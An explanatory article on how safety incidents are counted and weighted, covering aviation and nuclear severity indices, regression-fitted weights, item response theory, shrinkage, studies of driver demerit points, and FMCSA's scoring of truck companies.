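| Aircraft, vehicle or person wrongly on a runway, serious | 0.068 |
| Technical failure, least severe class included | 0.003 |

A stable index is easier to use, but its stability is little evidence that the weights are correct. An index that never changed would be perfectly stable but would give no warnings. Choosing weights for stability could even remove real changes in safety along with the noise. Pejovic calls weights "essentially value judgements" and warns against treating the index as an "absolute measuring stick".

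The way the index combines incidents is a bigger problem. It multiplies the number of events of each type by that type's weight, adds up the results and divides by the total number of events. Another version then divides this score by flight hours. If the total counts only the country's own events, as the formula suggests, the score before dividing by flight hours is the average severity of a report, so extra minor reports can lower it.

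Suppose a country logs one serious case of planes flying too close together and 20 significant ones. The weighted sum is about 0.33, and dividing it by the 21 events gives an index of 0.016. If the country then also logs 100 technical failures of the least severe class, the sum rises to 0.61, but dividing it by 121 events gives 0.005, so the index falls by two-thirds even though more went wrong.

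This may help explain why the European index fell in 2017, even though reported operational incidents rose by 65% and all reports by about 38%. Pejovic also found that countries with more reports tended to have lower scores after adjusting for flight hours, and suggested that these countries might have a better reporting culture. That may well be true, but dividing by the number of reports could produce the same pattern.

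### Adding grades as if they were quantities

Many organisations grade incidents from 1 to 5 and add up the grades. These grades are *ordinal*, meaning they rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A grade 4 incident is worse than a grade 2 incident, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose one site logs six incidents of grade 2 and another logs two of grade 5. Adding the grades gives 12 for the first site and 10 for the second. If the organisation had numbered the same five grades 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the totals would be 12 and 32. The ranking of the sites reverses even though the order of the grades is the same, so the ranking depends on how the organisation numbers the grades.

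The European aviation scheme doesn't add its letters, but it does add the weights of its barriers, which creates a similar problem. The weights 3 and 2 rank warning systems above planning, but adding them also assumes that a warning system counts exactly as much as planning and late recovery together. One small judgement can then change the score tenfold. When a cockpit warning prevents a collision between airliners, the weights add up to 5 if both later barriers are intact, and the score is 1,000. If the analyst assumes that one of those barriers had failed, the weights add up to 4, the score becomes 10,000, and the incident moves from elevated to high risk.

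Some comparisons are safe with ordinal grades. Let M_j be the number of incidents of grade j or worse, and let w_0 = 0. The severity-weighted score can then be written as

S = Σ (w_j − w_(j−1)) M_j

If worse grades always have higher weights, an operator that has more incidents than another when counting those at each grade or worse must also have a higher score, whatever the exact weights. An analyst can compare these counts before choosing any weights.

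### How much the ratio matters

If neither operator is worse at every severity grade, their ranking depends on how much more weight the worst incidents get than the mildest, and published scales differ greatly on this.

| Scale | Lowest weight above zero | Highest weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS points for industrial plants | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Factory demerits | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| EUROCONTROL's index | 0.00281 | 0.54646 | 194 |
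| Tewari and Paiva's losses | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| NRC precursors, up to certain core damage | 0.000001 | 1 | 1 million |
| European aviation scale | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the aviation scale includes events that were extremely unlikely to become accidents, while the CCPS scale only covers events serious enough to receive points. But a steep scale makes the total depend on very few incidents. One X1 counts as much as 10,000 incidents rated X5, the top of the low-risk range for a large airliner. An airline that had one near collision could halve its X5 incidents and hardly change its total.

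The NRC's data show how much the ratio can affect a conclusion. The two important precursors made up 65% of the total risk because each had about 67 times the average risk of the others. If each had ten times that risk, they would make up about 22% of the total, and in a plain count they are less than 3% of the precursors. A regulator who accepts the 65% figure should probably concentrate on losses of outside power, but would pay more attention to the common failures of backup generators if relying on the plain count.

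An organisation can test whether the exact weights matter by recalculating its ranking with the lowest and highest weights its experts find plausible. If the ranking changes, the organisation should work out the break-even weight, which was 15 for operators A and B. The experts then only have to judge whether the true ratio is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

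## The case for fitting the weights to accident data

Organisations that use a plain count assume that every incident deserves the same weight, and those that use a severity scale assume that experts know how the weights should differ. An organisation with enough past accidents can instead find out which types of incident tended to come before them and weight those types accordingly. The usual method is regression, although equal weights sometimes predicted better in Dawes's studies.

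### How regression sets the weights

The analyst first splits the past into an earlier and a later period. For the earlier period, the analyst counts each type of incident separately for every operator and divides each count by the operator's exposure. For the later period, the analyst needs only each operator's accidents and exposure. Regression then finds the weights b_1, b_2 and so on that make the later accidents most probable under the formula

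expected accidents = E × exp(c + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + …)

Here x_k is the earlier rate of incident type k, E is the later exposure, and c sets the accident rate of an operator with an empty log. Statisticians call the exposure term an *offset* because they don't estimate a weight for it. Twice as many hours mean twice as many expected accidents.

The sum of the b_k x_k terms is a severity-weighted score with fitted weights. Suppose operators A and B each worked 100,000 hours, and the weights fitted to industry data are 0.02 for each minor incident per 100,000 hours and 0.10 for each severe one. A had 40 minor incidents, so it scores 0.8, and its expected accident rate is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times that of an operator with no logged incidents. B had 10 minor incidents and 2 severe ones, so it scores 0.4, and its expected rate is about 1.5 times that of an operator with no logged incidents.

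Using raw counts instead of rates can give absurd results. An operator as careful as A but ten times its size would log about 400 minor incidents, and the formula would predict an accident rate e^8 (about 3,000) times that of an operator with an empty log.

*Poisson regression* assumes that accidents vary around their expected number, μ, only by chance. Operators also differ in ways the log doesn't record, so their accidents usually vary more than that. *Negative binomial regression* allows for this with a variance of μ + μ²/φ, where a smaller φ means larger unexplained differences. If these differences are large, Poisson regression makes the weights look more certain than they are. The choice may not affect the weights much, however. *Strategies for Estimating Driver Accident Risk* (Gebers, 1999) reports that six regression methods, including these two, gave almost identical results on which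 variables mattered for predicting drivers' accidents.

### When a severe offence gets a low weight

Gebers compared the offences of about 140,000 California drivers in 1984–87 with their accidents in 1988–91. He used logistic regression, which predicts whether a driver will have any accident rather than how many. He had no data on distance driven. The table shows some of the weights, adjusted for age, sex, licence class and earlier accidents. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

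| Offence | Penalty points in law | Fitted weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 1 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Unsafe turn | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Ignoring a sign or signal | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Speeding | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Hit and run | 2 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Driving under the influence | 2 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Reckless driving | 2 | −0.17 | 0.09 |

A fitted weight measures only what an offence adds to the other variables in the model, so a negative weight doesn't mean that drivers with that offence are low-risk. The weight for reckless driving was equivalent to 16% lower odds of a later accident. Driving under the influence also had a negative weight, although drivers convicted of it averaged 0.25 later accidents, compared with 0.15 for drivers with no offences. Their other offences, earlier accidents and personal details already accounted for the extra risk. When Gebers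 used only the 17 types of offence, the weight for driving under the influence rose to 0.04, so even its sign depends on what else is in the model.

Punishment probably lowers these weights too, because a driver with a suspended licence drives less. The same problem arises wherever a regulator responds strongly to severe incidents. If the response prevents accidents, the incident looks less dangerous than it would be if nobody acted. The weight for reckless driving is also subject to chance, because only 912 drivers had a conviction for it. These weights are for predicting whether an accident will happen, so if impaired drivers have deadlier accidents, their offence would deserve a higher weight in a forecast of harm.

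A fitted weight can also have a misleading sign when the data mix different kinds of work. The National Academies report that truck companies the US regulator flagged for problems with driver fitness had a lower crash rate than the national average. But among companies that haul goods for hire, mostly with trailers, the flagged ones had 7.21 crashes per 100 vehicles, against an average of 5.20 for companies that mostly use such vehicles. This comparison leaves out companies that make many short trips, which seldom end in serious crashes.

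An incident with a weight near zero therefore adds little to the forecast, but the rule it breaks may still be useful. A negative weight can be correct if the incident is a precaution, as an abandoned landing often is. Otherwise, an organisation should usually set the weight to zero or merge the incident with a similar type, because a negative weight would let operators improve their scores by having more of those incidents.

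### Item response theory

Accidents are often too rare for regression to give reliable weights. *Item response theory* avoids this problem by using only the pattern of incidents. It is best known from exams, where analysts infer a student's ability from the answers because they can't observe it directly. A question is a good test of ability if strong students usually get it right and weak students usually get it wrong. The National Academies proposed treating each type of violation as a question and a truck company's safety as the hidden ability.

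If p is the probability that an inspector finds violation k at company i, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β_k + α_k θ_i

The hidden safety level θ_i is 0 for an average company and, in this version, higher for a less safe one. β_k sets how common the violation is at an average company, so it is very negative for rare violations. α_k measures how sharply the violation separates safe companies from unsafe ones, and it replaces the expert's severity weight.

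Spertus (2017), in *Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data*, fitted this model to 865 large truck companies and 35 types of unsafe driving violation. Following too closely had a β of −5.5 and an α of 0.87, so inspectors should find it in about 0.4% of inspections at an average company and 2.3% at a company with a θ of 2, which is worse than about 98% of companies. Improper passing had a β of −7.3 and an α of only 0.43. The same difference in safety therefore makes it little more than twice as likely, rising from 0.07% to 0.16%, compared with more than five times as likely for following too closely.

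The model estimates α, β and θ together, and a violation gets a high α if it tends to occur at companies that also commit many others. The hidden level is therefore whatever makes the violations occur together. This could be carelessness, but it could also be strict inspectors on a company's usual routes.

In Spertus's results, speeding by 6–10 miles per hour had an α of 0.76, and speeding by 15 or more had an α of 0.46. Mild speeding was the better guide to a company's other violations, but this is not evidence that it leads to more crashes, because the model did not include crash data. The hidden level almost reproduced the number of violations per inspection, and its rank correlation with crashes per mile was only 0.23. Spertus meant the work as a proof of concept on a small part of the data, and the regulator later tested the method more fully on truck companies.

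The link between the hidden level and accidents therefore has to be tested separately. The National Academies suggest using a Poisson regression to predict each company's crashes in the following year from its hidden level, with miles driven as the offset. This is probably the best use of item response theory, because inspectors can record 899 types of violation, far too many to weight using crash data alone. If the model first reduces them to one hidden level, the crash data are needed only to estimate how that level relates to crashes.

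### Shrinkage

An operator with a short record can have a terrible or perfect incident rate by luck. *Shrinkage* moves each operator's rate towards the average for similar operators, and moves it further if the record is short. Suppose incidents follow a Poisson distribution and operators' true rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that allows only positive values. The best estimate of an operator's true rate is then

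(a + n) / (b + exposure)

where n is the number of incidents it logged. This is the same as adding a imaginary incidents and b imaginary hours to every operator's log. Suppose a is 4 and b is 2 thousand hours, so the average operator has 2 incidents per thousand hours. An operator with 6 incidents in 1 thousand hours has an estimated rate of (4 + 6) / (2 + 1) = 3.3 per thousand hours, not 6.

| Incidents | Thousand hours | Raw rate | Estimated rate |
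|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 600 | 100 | 6 | 5.9 |

The values of a and b come from the differences between operators. The operators' true rates have an average of a/b and a variance of a/b², so here the standard deviation is 1 per thousand hours. If it were 0.5, a would be 16 and b would be 8, and the operator with 6 incidents in a thousand hours would have an estimated rate of 2.4. An extreme rate is more likely to be luck when operators are very alike.

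Road engineers use the same method to combine a site's own crashes with a forecast from similar sites. In training slides from MoDOT, Missouri's transport department, the forecast gets a reliability weight between 0 and 1, and the site's own record gets the rest. With negative binomial regression, the forecast's weight is 1 / (1 + μ/φ). If the forecast μ from an operator's incident log is 0.5 accidents and φ is 2, the weight is 0.8. If the operator then has one accident, its estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

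Even a good estimate can leave doubt about which operators are worst. The National Academies give an imaginary example in which a regulator wants to find the worst two of five companies. One company has a score of 0.65, but the score is so uncertain that the company has only a 60% chance of being among the worst two. Another company has a better score, 0.45, but a 96% chance. The National Academies recommend ranking companies by this probability. They acknowledge that small companies would then rarely rank as unsafe unless the regulator compared them only with one another.

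### Too few accidents

The most serious objection to fitted weights is that most organisations have too few accidents to estimate them. A company that has one accident every few years cannot fit its own weights. Even among 140,000 California drivers, only 240 had a hit-and-run conviction, so the true weight of that offence could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.43. A hit-and-run conviction might predict accidents better than a conviction for following too closely does, or it might not predict them at all. If the true weight is 0.11, researchers would need about 18 times as many drivers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

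Such a company can pool its data with others or use a longer period. According to a research summary by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2020), counting past incidents over more years makes accident forecasts more accurate. Analysts can also fit the weights to a more common outcome. In a 1975 study by Harano of drivers with bad records, described in another California DMV summary (2020), an equation designed to predict convictions predicted later accidents almost as well as one designed to predict accidents. It would still be risky to assume that minor outcomes are good substitutes in other fields.

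Analysts can also start from expert weights and adjust them as data arrive, as the National Academies proposed. Weights for rare violations would stay close to the experts' values, while weights for common ones would depend almost entirely on the data. The same calculation can shrink the weight of a rare violation towards the average for all violations.

*Overfitting* means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data. In ordinary linear regression, k useless predictors appear on average to explain k / (n − 1) of the variation among n operators. Ten types of incident with no connection to accidents would seem to explain about a fifth of the variation among 50 operators. Analysts can detect this by fitting the weights on some operators and testing them on others.

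### Changing rules and behaviour

Fitted weights also go out of date when rules, equipment or working methods change. An incident that used to warn of accidents may become harmless after a redesign, and a new type of incident has no history. The National Academies expect the regulator to refit its model every month. *Appendix HSM Part C*, from the *Highway Safety Manual*, describes the simpler remedy of multiplying every forecast by the ratio of observed to predicted accidents. If a formula predicted 80 accidents and 100 happened, the factor would be 1.25. This corrects the overall level but leaves the ranking of operators unchanged, so it can't correct weights that have become wrong relative to one another.

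People who know the formula may also change what gets into the log. California drivers could have a ticket dismissed, and so avoid its penalty points, by completing traffic school. Gebers found that each dismissal raised the odds of a later accident by 41%, compared with 10% for each other ticket. A points total that ignored dismissals therefore missed useful information, though the finding doesn't prove that drivers went to traffic school to protect bad records. The model that counted dismissals separately fit best of the 17 that Gebers compared. Other organisations can also log appeals, reclassifications and other ways of avoiding a penalty, and test whether these predict accidents.

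### Two or three severity classes

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by having experts sort its incidents into two or three broad classes, and then fitting one weight per class to the accident data.

Gebers fitted weights for offences that carried zero, one and two penalty points, and got 0.04, 0.16 and 0.10 respectively. A two-point offence should therefore count for less than a one-point offence. Its weight is also below 0.32, double the one-point weight, by far more than chance would explain. The standard error for the two-point class was only 0.03, compared with 0.17 for hit and run alone, because the class combined several offences.

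The table compares three models that all included age, sex, licence class and earlier accidents. It shows how many accidents the drivers with the highest predicted risk later had.

| How the model treated offences | Accidents among top 1,000 drivers | Accidents among top 10,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| One total count | 577 | 4,123 |
| Three penalty classes | 603 | 4,173 |
| 17 separate types | 603 | 4,206 |

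Three classes did about as well as 17 types, and neither did much better than a plain count. Gebers tested the models on the same drivers used to fit them, which tends to favour the model with the most weights. The small lead of the 17 types among the top 10,000 may therefore not be real.

Fitting weights to broad classes also requires fewer accidents. If Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 observations per predictor applies to accidents, an organisation would need 45 to 60 accidents to fit three classes and 255 to 340 to fit 17 types. This is a rough guide, because a class with very few incidents would need more accidents.

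The classes still have to make sense. California's one-point class combined following too closely (weight 0.36) with speeding (0.13). Lawmakers grouped offences by how much punishment they deserved, and a grouping based on how incidents lead to accidents might predict better. Experts should choose the classes before they see the fitted weights, because redrawing them afterwards to improve the fit is another form of overfitting.

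## What driving records show

Licensing agencies keep long records of offences and crashes, and these records provide a good test of whether severity helps to predict accidents. Many agencies also run a points system, which is a severity-weighted score with fixed weights. In California, car drivers who collect four points in a year, six in two years or eight in three may lose their licence. Gebers observes that the number of points for an offence is often based on judgement, not data.

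### Five models of Victorian drivers

Diamantopoulou and colleagues compared counts, points and fitted weights on the same drivers in Victoria, using five models to predict casualty crashes. The base model included licence suspensions but no other offences, and the other four added drivers' offences in different forms.

| Added to the base model | Weights on offences |
|---|---|
| Total number of offences | The same for every offence |
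| Total demerit points | In proportion to the points set by law |
| Number of offences at each point level | One fitted weight per level |
| Number of offences in each category | One fitted weight per category |

If n_j is the number of offences worth j points, the first three models add these terms:

total offences: b (n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 + n_6)

total points: b (n_1 + 2n_2 + 3n_3 + 4n_4 + 6n_6)

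separate levels: b_1 n_1 + b_2 n_2 + b_3 n_3 + b_4 n_4 + b_6 n_6

Both totals are special cases of the formula with separate levels. The five fitted weights were neither roughly equal, as they would be if all offences were equally good warnings, nor in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 : 4 : 6, as they would be if the legal severity weights were right. The models with separate levels and separate categories both fitted the later crashes better than either total did, and chance would produce such a gap less than four times in 10,000.

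The number of penalty points for an offence was a poor guide to crash risk. Drivers with a four-point offence had the highest risk, followed by those with three-point, one-point, six-point and two-point offences. Among the ten possible pairs of these levels, the offence with more points had the higher risk in six, compared with an average of five if the order were random.

The order alone doesn't show how large the differences were, and six-point offences may have been too rare for a reliable estimate. The comparison also excludes drink-driving, which carried no demerit points. Drivers who had lost their licence in 1991–92 had a higher crash risk, so some kinds of serious misconduct may still be a useful warning.

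Grouping offences by point level predicted crashes as well as grouping them by category. In both cases, 62 of the 500 highest-scoring drivers later crashed, compared with about 37 for the base model. The legal point levels therefore seem to group offences sensibly, but the number of points assigned to each group seems wrong.

These figures don't show how much the separate counts improved on a single total, because the base model left out demerit-point offences. A plain count might have found nearly as many of the 62. The study's summary also ranks both totals below the separate counts but doesn't rank them against each other. Comparing number and severity directly therefore requires the records from Ontario and California.

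### Number against points in Ontario

Chipman and Morgan (1974), in *The predictive value of driver demerit points in Ontario*, called demerit points the best available means of identifying high-risk drivers. Points predicted collisions much better than earlier collisions or basic personal details did. But they did not compare points with a plain count of convictions.

Two years later, the same researchers reported following drivers from five point levels for four and a half years. Drivers who began with more points had more convictions and more collisions in each of the nine six-month periods. This time, Chipman and Morgan (1976), in *The driver demerit point systems in Ontario as a long-term predictor*, judged the simple frequency of convictions to be the most promising predictor. The two papers are compatible, since points did best only when the comparison left out conviction frequency.

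A much larger Ontario study supports the later view. Smiley et al. (1989), in *Accidents, convictions, and demerit points*, examined the records of 827,955 drivers for 1981–84 and compared 16 ways of estimating a driver's *accident potential*, the number of accidents expected from that driver in a given period. They wanted to identify drivers whose potential was more than four times the average. A model that used only total convictions identified 50% more of these drivers than demerit points did.

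For every 100 high-risk drivers that the points identified, a plain count identified about 150 and the best model about 200. The best model used age, sex, all earlier accidents and 14 categories of conviction, each with a fitted weight. Dropping the legal weights brought about half of the total improvement, and the other half required personal details, accident records and a finer breakdown of convictions.

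Accident potential is an estimate, however, so these figures are not counts of drivers who later crashed. Even the best model's own estimates imply that it made many mistakes. Of the 10,000 drivers it ranked highest, an estimated 3,757 had more than four times the average potential, but an estimated 792 were safer than average.

### Number against points in California

Gebers counted actual accidents. The table ranks his California drivers by their earlier records, without using age or sex, and shows how many accidents the worst-ranked drivers had in the next four years. A citation is a traffic ticket.

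| Drivers ranked by | Accidents among top 1,000 | Accidents among top 10,000 | Accidents among top 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty points | 453 | 3,619 | 6,539 |
| Earlier accidents | 490 | 3,396 | 5,979 |
| Total citations | 506 | 3,790 | 6,681 |
| 17 types of citation, fitted weights | 510 | 3,748 | 6,605 |
| Total citations and earlier accidents | 560 | 3,965 | 6,940 |

A random 1,000 drivers would have had about 200 accidents. The count predicted accidents better than the penalty points at every cut-off, but its lead shrank from 12% among the top 1,000 drivers to 5% among the top 10,000 and 2% among the top 20,000. When Gebers flagged about as many drivers as later had accidents, the count identified 25.6% of the drivers who had one and the points 25.3%. Flagging the same number at random would have identified about 17%. An agency that sends letters to a large share of drivers could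 therefore use either measure, but one that can interview only a few hundred has some reason to prefer the count.

This comparison tests more than severity weights, because California's points also leave out tickets that carry zero points and include a driver's at-fault accidents. The points predicted accidents less well than the citation count, even though the accident information should have helped. Adding all earlier accidents to the citation count raised the number of drivers correctly identified among the top 1,000 from 506 to 560.

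The 17 fitted weights hardly improved on the count among the top 1,000 and did slightly worse than it among the larger groups, even though Gebers fitted them to the same drivers. This is hard to reconcile with the Victorian result unless separate counts have a real but small benefit.

An older Californian study used a stricter test, checking its formulas on drivers whose records had not been used to fit them. Gebers reports that McConnell and Hagen (1980) took over 200,000 drivers and defined five high-risk groups by their combinations of major and minor citations over three years. They fitted a separate formula to each group, then checked the formulas against the next three years of accidents in fresh samples. The groups predicted accidents better than the state's points did, and formulas that used only total convictions and total accidents did better still. Another report by the California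 DMV, also on more than 200,000 drivers, found that total citations were the most significant predictor of accidents, ahead of earlier accidents.

### The offences that warn of crashes

Legal points predict accidents poorly partly because they treat some useful warnings as minor or ignore them. In a study of nearly two million drivers in British Columbia by Chen, Cooper and Pinili (1995), described by Gebers, the violations most strongly linked to later at-fault accidents were failing to give way and disobeying traffic signals. In California, following too closely and unsafe turns had the highest fitted weights of the offences shown earlier, although each carries a single point. All of these offences are close to being precursors because they bring one vehicle into another's path or leave it too little room to stop, so an accident can follow if just one other person is slow to react.

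Chen, Cooper and Pinili also found that earlier at-fault accidents predicted later ones better than convictions did, identifying up to 23% more high-risk drivers. In California, however, citations predicted slightly better than earlier accidents. The difference may arise because the Canadian study counted only accidents that were the driver's fault, while Gebers counted all accidents. The Canadian study also didn't test whether separate types of violation predicted better than their sum, so it shows which offences stand out but not whether an agency should weight them differently.

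The clearest gap in the penalty scales is that some tickets carry zero points. Gebers and Peck (2003), in *Development and Evaluation of a Risk Management Strategy for Reducing Crash Risk*, used the 1993–95 records of about 187,000 California drivers to predict their crashes in 1996–98. Their models predicted crashes better than the state's points did and identified many high-risk drivers whom the state had never warned or sanctioned. Most of these drivers had crashes, ordinary citations or tickets that a court had dismissed after traffic school. Others had several zero-point tickets that, together with other entries, indicated a crash risk as high as that of drivers legally classed as negligent.

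Gebers's fitted weights suggest that a zero-point ticket should count for about a quarter as much as a one-point ticket. A plain count treats the two equally, while the legal point system ignores zero-point tickets. Ignoring them seems to have made predictions less accurate than overweighting them did.

### When the forecast is of harm

Most of these studies predict how many drivers will crash, or how often. Severe offences might still deserve heavy weights in forecasts of how badly people will be hurt, which have been studied less. *A systematic review of statistical models and outcomes* screened 1,105 records for studies that use drivers' histories to predict fatal and serious injury crashes, and kept 20.

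Ho, Rao and colleagues (2015), in *The Journey from Traffic Offender to Severe Road Trauma Victim*, linked the offence records of 7,137 injured drivers and motorcyclists in Western Australia to their hospital treatment between 1998 and 2013. Of these, 1,020 needed intensive care or died. The table shows how much each earlier offence multiplied the odds of that outcome, after adjusting for age, sex, years of holding a licence and the other offences.

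| Earlier offence | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving | 2.83 | 2.22–3.61 |
| Not wearing a seat belt | 1.64 | 1.38–1.94 |
| Careless driving | 1.42 | 0.99–2.04 |
| Using a handheld device | 1.40 | 1.02–1.92 |
| Speeding | 1.01 | 0.99–1.04 |
| Running a red light | 0.92 | 0.79–1.06 |

These results differ sharply from the accident forecasts. Disobeying signals was among the best predictors of an accident in British Columbia, but had no clear link here with how badly a patient was hurt. Drink-driving had a slightly negative weight in California when Gebers predicted whether a driver would have any accident, but it had the strongest link with serious injury in Western Australia. People who don't wear seat belts may crash no more often than others and still be hurt worse when they do. In the earlier notation, a seat-belt offence can have an ordinary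 p_k and a high h_k.

Ho and colleagues also compared the number of offences with the number of demerit points. The model that used the number of offences classified 85.4% of patients correctly, as did the model that used separate types of offence, while the model that used points classified 84.4% correctly. These figures don't show which measure predicts better. Only 1,020 of the 7,137 patients needed intensive care or died, so predicting that none of them would have either outcome would have been correct 85.7% of the time.

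The study's hospital and licence records may also have been linked incorrectly. Of its 10,330 patients, 267 died, but none of the 4,061 without an earlier offence did. Bad driving is unlikely to explain such a complete split, while a linking fault could. Even if the links are sound, everybody in the study was already in hospital, so the table covers the harm of a crash but not the chance of having one. An agency would need both to set its weights.

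### Mileage, policing and lost licences

Chipman and Morgan warned in 1974 that, without data on exposure, they couldn't separate bad driving from a lot of driving. Differences in mileage alone can make past offences predict crashes. Suppose half of all drivers cover 20,000 miles a year, the other half cover 5,000, and all of them are equally careful on every mile. Over some period, the first half average 1.2 offences each and the second half 0.3. About 90% of the drivers with two or more offences will come from the high-mileage half. If everybody keeps driving as much as before, these repeat offenders will have about twice as many crashes as drivers with clean records.

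This probably favours the count over severity. Common, minor offences add up roughly in line with miles driven, whereas one rare offence reveals little about mileage. A plain count may therefore look better than it should to an agency that wants to know who drives badly.

Mileage is unlikely to explain everything, however. In a study by Peck and Kuan (1983), which Gebers summarises, driving records and measures of exposure predicted accidents about equally well, and using both worked better than using either alone. The area where a driver lived also improved the predictions.

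An offence enters the record only if somebody detects it, so counts also depend on policing. Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Crashes Using Traffic Offences*, give the example of one place where police ticket drivers at 5 km/h over the speed limit and another where they wait until 10 km/h, so that two equally fast drivers would have different counts. Crashes can also lead to citations. In Californian data from the 1960s, the correlation between citations and crashes fell from 0.27 to 0.23 when researchers removed citations that arose from a crash.

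Penalties distort the comparison in the opposite direction from mileage, by making severe offences look less predictive of crashes. A driver who loses their licence for six months of a two-year follow-up, and obeys the ban, has a quarter less time to crash. If that driver is a third more dangerous than average on the road, the two effects cancel out and the offence seems unrelated to crashes. This could be one reason why six-point offences ranked below one-point offences in Victoria. The Victorian models included licences lost in 1991–92, but drivers could still lose their licences during the follow-up.

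Milder penalties can also change behaviour. According to *Traffic offending and deterrence*, a study of drivers in Victoria, Australia, over about 13 years, the points system seemed to work on first-time offenders but not on repeat offenders. If so, drivers with one offence became safer afterwards, while drivers with several did not. That would strengthen the link between a high count and later crashes, even if the two groups had been equally dangerous at the start.

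An agency that keeps its penalties the same can still use such records to forecast crashes, since the forecasts already include the effect of the penalties. But it shouldn't stop suspending drivers for an offence just because its fitted weight is low.

### How much a driving record can predict

Neither a count nor a severity-weighted score predicts individual crashes well, which limits how much the choice between them matters. Barraclough and colleagues combined 144 results from 99 studies, most of which compared offences and crashes over the same period. The average correlation was 0.18 over about three years, so offences accounted for only 3% of the variation in crashes. The correlation was generally stronger among younger drivers and seemed to be weakening over the decades.

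Luck sets a low ceiling on any such correlation. If m is the average number of accidents per driver and c is the standard deviation of drivers' true accident rates divided by their mean, then even a perfect measure of true risk has a correlation with accidents of only

√( m c² / (1 + m c²) )

With an average of 0.2 accidents, as in Gebers's four-year follow-up, and a c of 1, the ceiling is about 0.41. A correlation of 0.18 would then mean that offences capture about a fifth of the real differences in risk between drivers, considerably more than 3%. The value of c is an assumption. If drivers differ less than it implies, the ceiling is lower and offences capture a larger share of those differences.

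Driving records also lose predictive value over time. In *The stability of accident and collision rates among drivers*, Chipman (1975) found that drivers in each point group kept collecting points and convictions at a fairly steady rate, but points from three or more years earlier did little to identify who was currently at high risk of an accident. This is consistent with the California DMV's finding that longer records improve forecasts, because old offences can improve a forecast based on recent ones even if they predict poorly on their own.

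Most accidents happen to drivers with ordinary records because there are so many of them. The 10,000 California drivers with the most citations made up 7% of Gebers's sample and had at most 15% of its later accidents. Gebers and Peck therefore recommended cheap measures, such as warning letters, brochures and self-study kits, for most of the high-risk drivers whom the point system had missed. They thought it wrong to punish people for zero-point tickets but saw no harm in writing to them. They calculated that even a letter with a very small effect could prevent enough crashes to cover its cost.

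## What truck company inspections show

A large truck company can collect thousands of violations, while a driver may get only one ticket in several years. The company's violations reflect its hiring, training and repairs as well as each driver's behaviour, so its record is closer than a single driver's to the logs that most organisations keep. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has scored truck and bus companies on their violations since 2010. It later tested how well the scores would work with almost all the severity weighting removed.

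The agency uses scores from its Safety Measurement System to choose which companies to warn, inspect or investigate. The system therefore only has to rank companies, and it doesn't forecast a number of crashes.

### From a roadside inspection to a percentile

Inspectors, who are mostly state or local police, carry out more than 3.5 million roadside inspections a year. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) sorts the violations they find into six categories: unsafe driving, working hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness, which covers licences, training and medical requirements. A seventh category covers past crashes. The system scores each category separately and never adds the scores together.

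Each violation has a severity weight from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest crash risk within its category. In some categories, such as working hours, a violation gets 2 extra points if it led to an *out-of-service order*, which keeps the driver or vehicle off the road until someone fixes the problem. The total for one inspection can't exceed 30 in any category, so if an inspection finds three violations with a weight of 10 in one category, a fourth doesn't raise the total.

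The system then multiplies the points by a time weight, which is 3 for the past six months, 2 for the six months before that and 1 for the year before that. Anything older than two years drops out. For most categories, the score is

Σ (severity points × time weight) / Σ (time weights of all relevant inspections)

Suppose inspectors have checked a small company's drivers five times. The severity weights here are invented.

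| Age of inspection | Severity points for working hours | Time weight | Points × time weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 (7, plus 2 for an out-of-service order) | 3 | 27 |
| 5 months | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 months | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 14 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 months | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 38 |

The company scores 38 / 10 = 3.8. Inspections with no violations add to the denominator, so they lower the score. The newest violation contributes 71% of the points. If every violation had a severity weight of 1, the newest would still contribute half because of the time weights.

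Unsafe driving needs a different measure of exposure, because speeding is often the reason for the inspection. If police stopped a company's trucks only for speeding, every inspection would include a violation, and the company would get the same score per inspection whether police stopped its trucks twice or 200 times. For unsafe driving and past crashes, the system therefore divides by the number of vehicles, with an adjustment for companies whose vehicles cover more miles than usual.

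Finally, the system ranks the company against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. Most companies become candidates for intervention at the 65th percentile for unsafe driving, working hours or past crashes, and at the 80th for the other categories. The thresholds are generally lower for bus companies and companies that carry hazardous materials, because their crashes often do more harm. The agency can therefore account for harm without changing violation weights.

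### Where the 1-to-10 weights came from

The agency's analysts first assigned each violation to a category. Enforcement experts then grouped similar violations, and every violation in a group received the same weight. This let the analysts include violations that inspectors rarely find. Next, the analysts ran a negative binomial regression on the records of individual truck drivers to estimate how strongly each group was related to crashes.

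The regression estimated only the chance of a crash, so federal and state enforcement staff adjusted the results for how severe the crashes might be. The analysts then tested different sets of weights by scoring companies on old data and checking their crashes over the next 18 months.

The weights therefore come partly from a regression and partly from experts, and they combine the chance of a crash with its likely harm. Nobody can tell from a weight of 7 how much came from each source. The agency has since changed weights on the advice of experts. Violations for badly secured loads all had a weight of 10 until truck companies and police objected that this was too high. In 2012, the agency added violations for texting and using a hand-held phone while driving, also with a weight of 10.

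If a driver contests a ticket for a violation and the court convicts the driver of a different charge, the company can have the violation's weight cut to 1. If the court dismisses the ticket, the company can have the violation removed.

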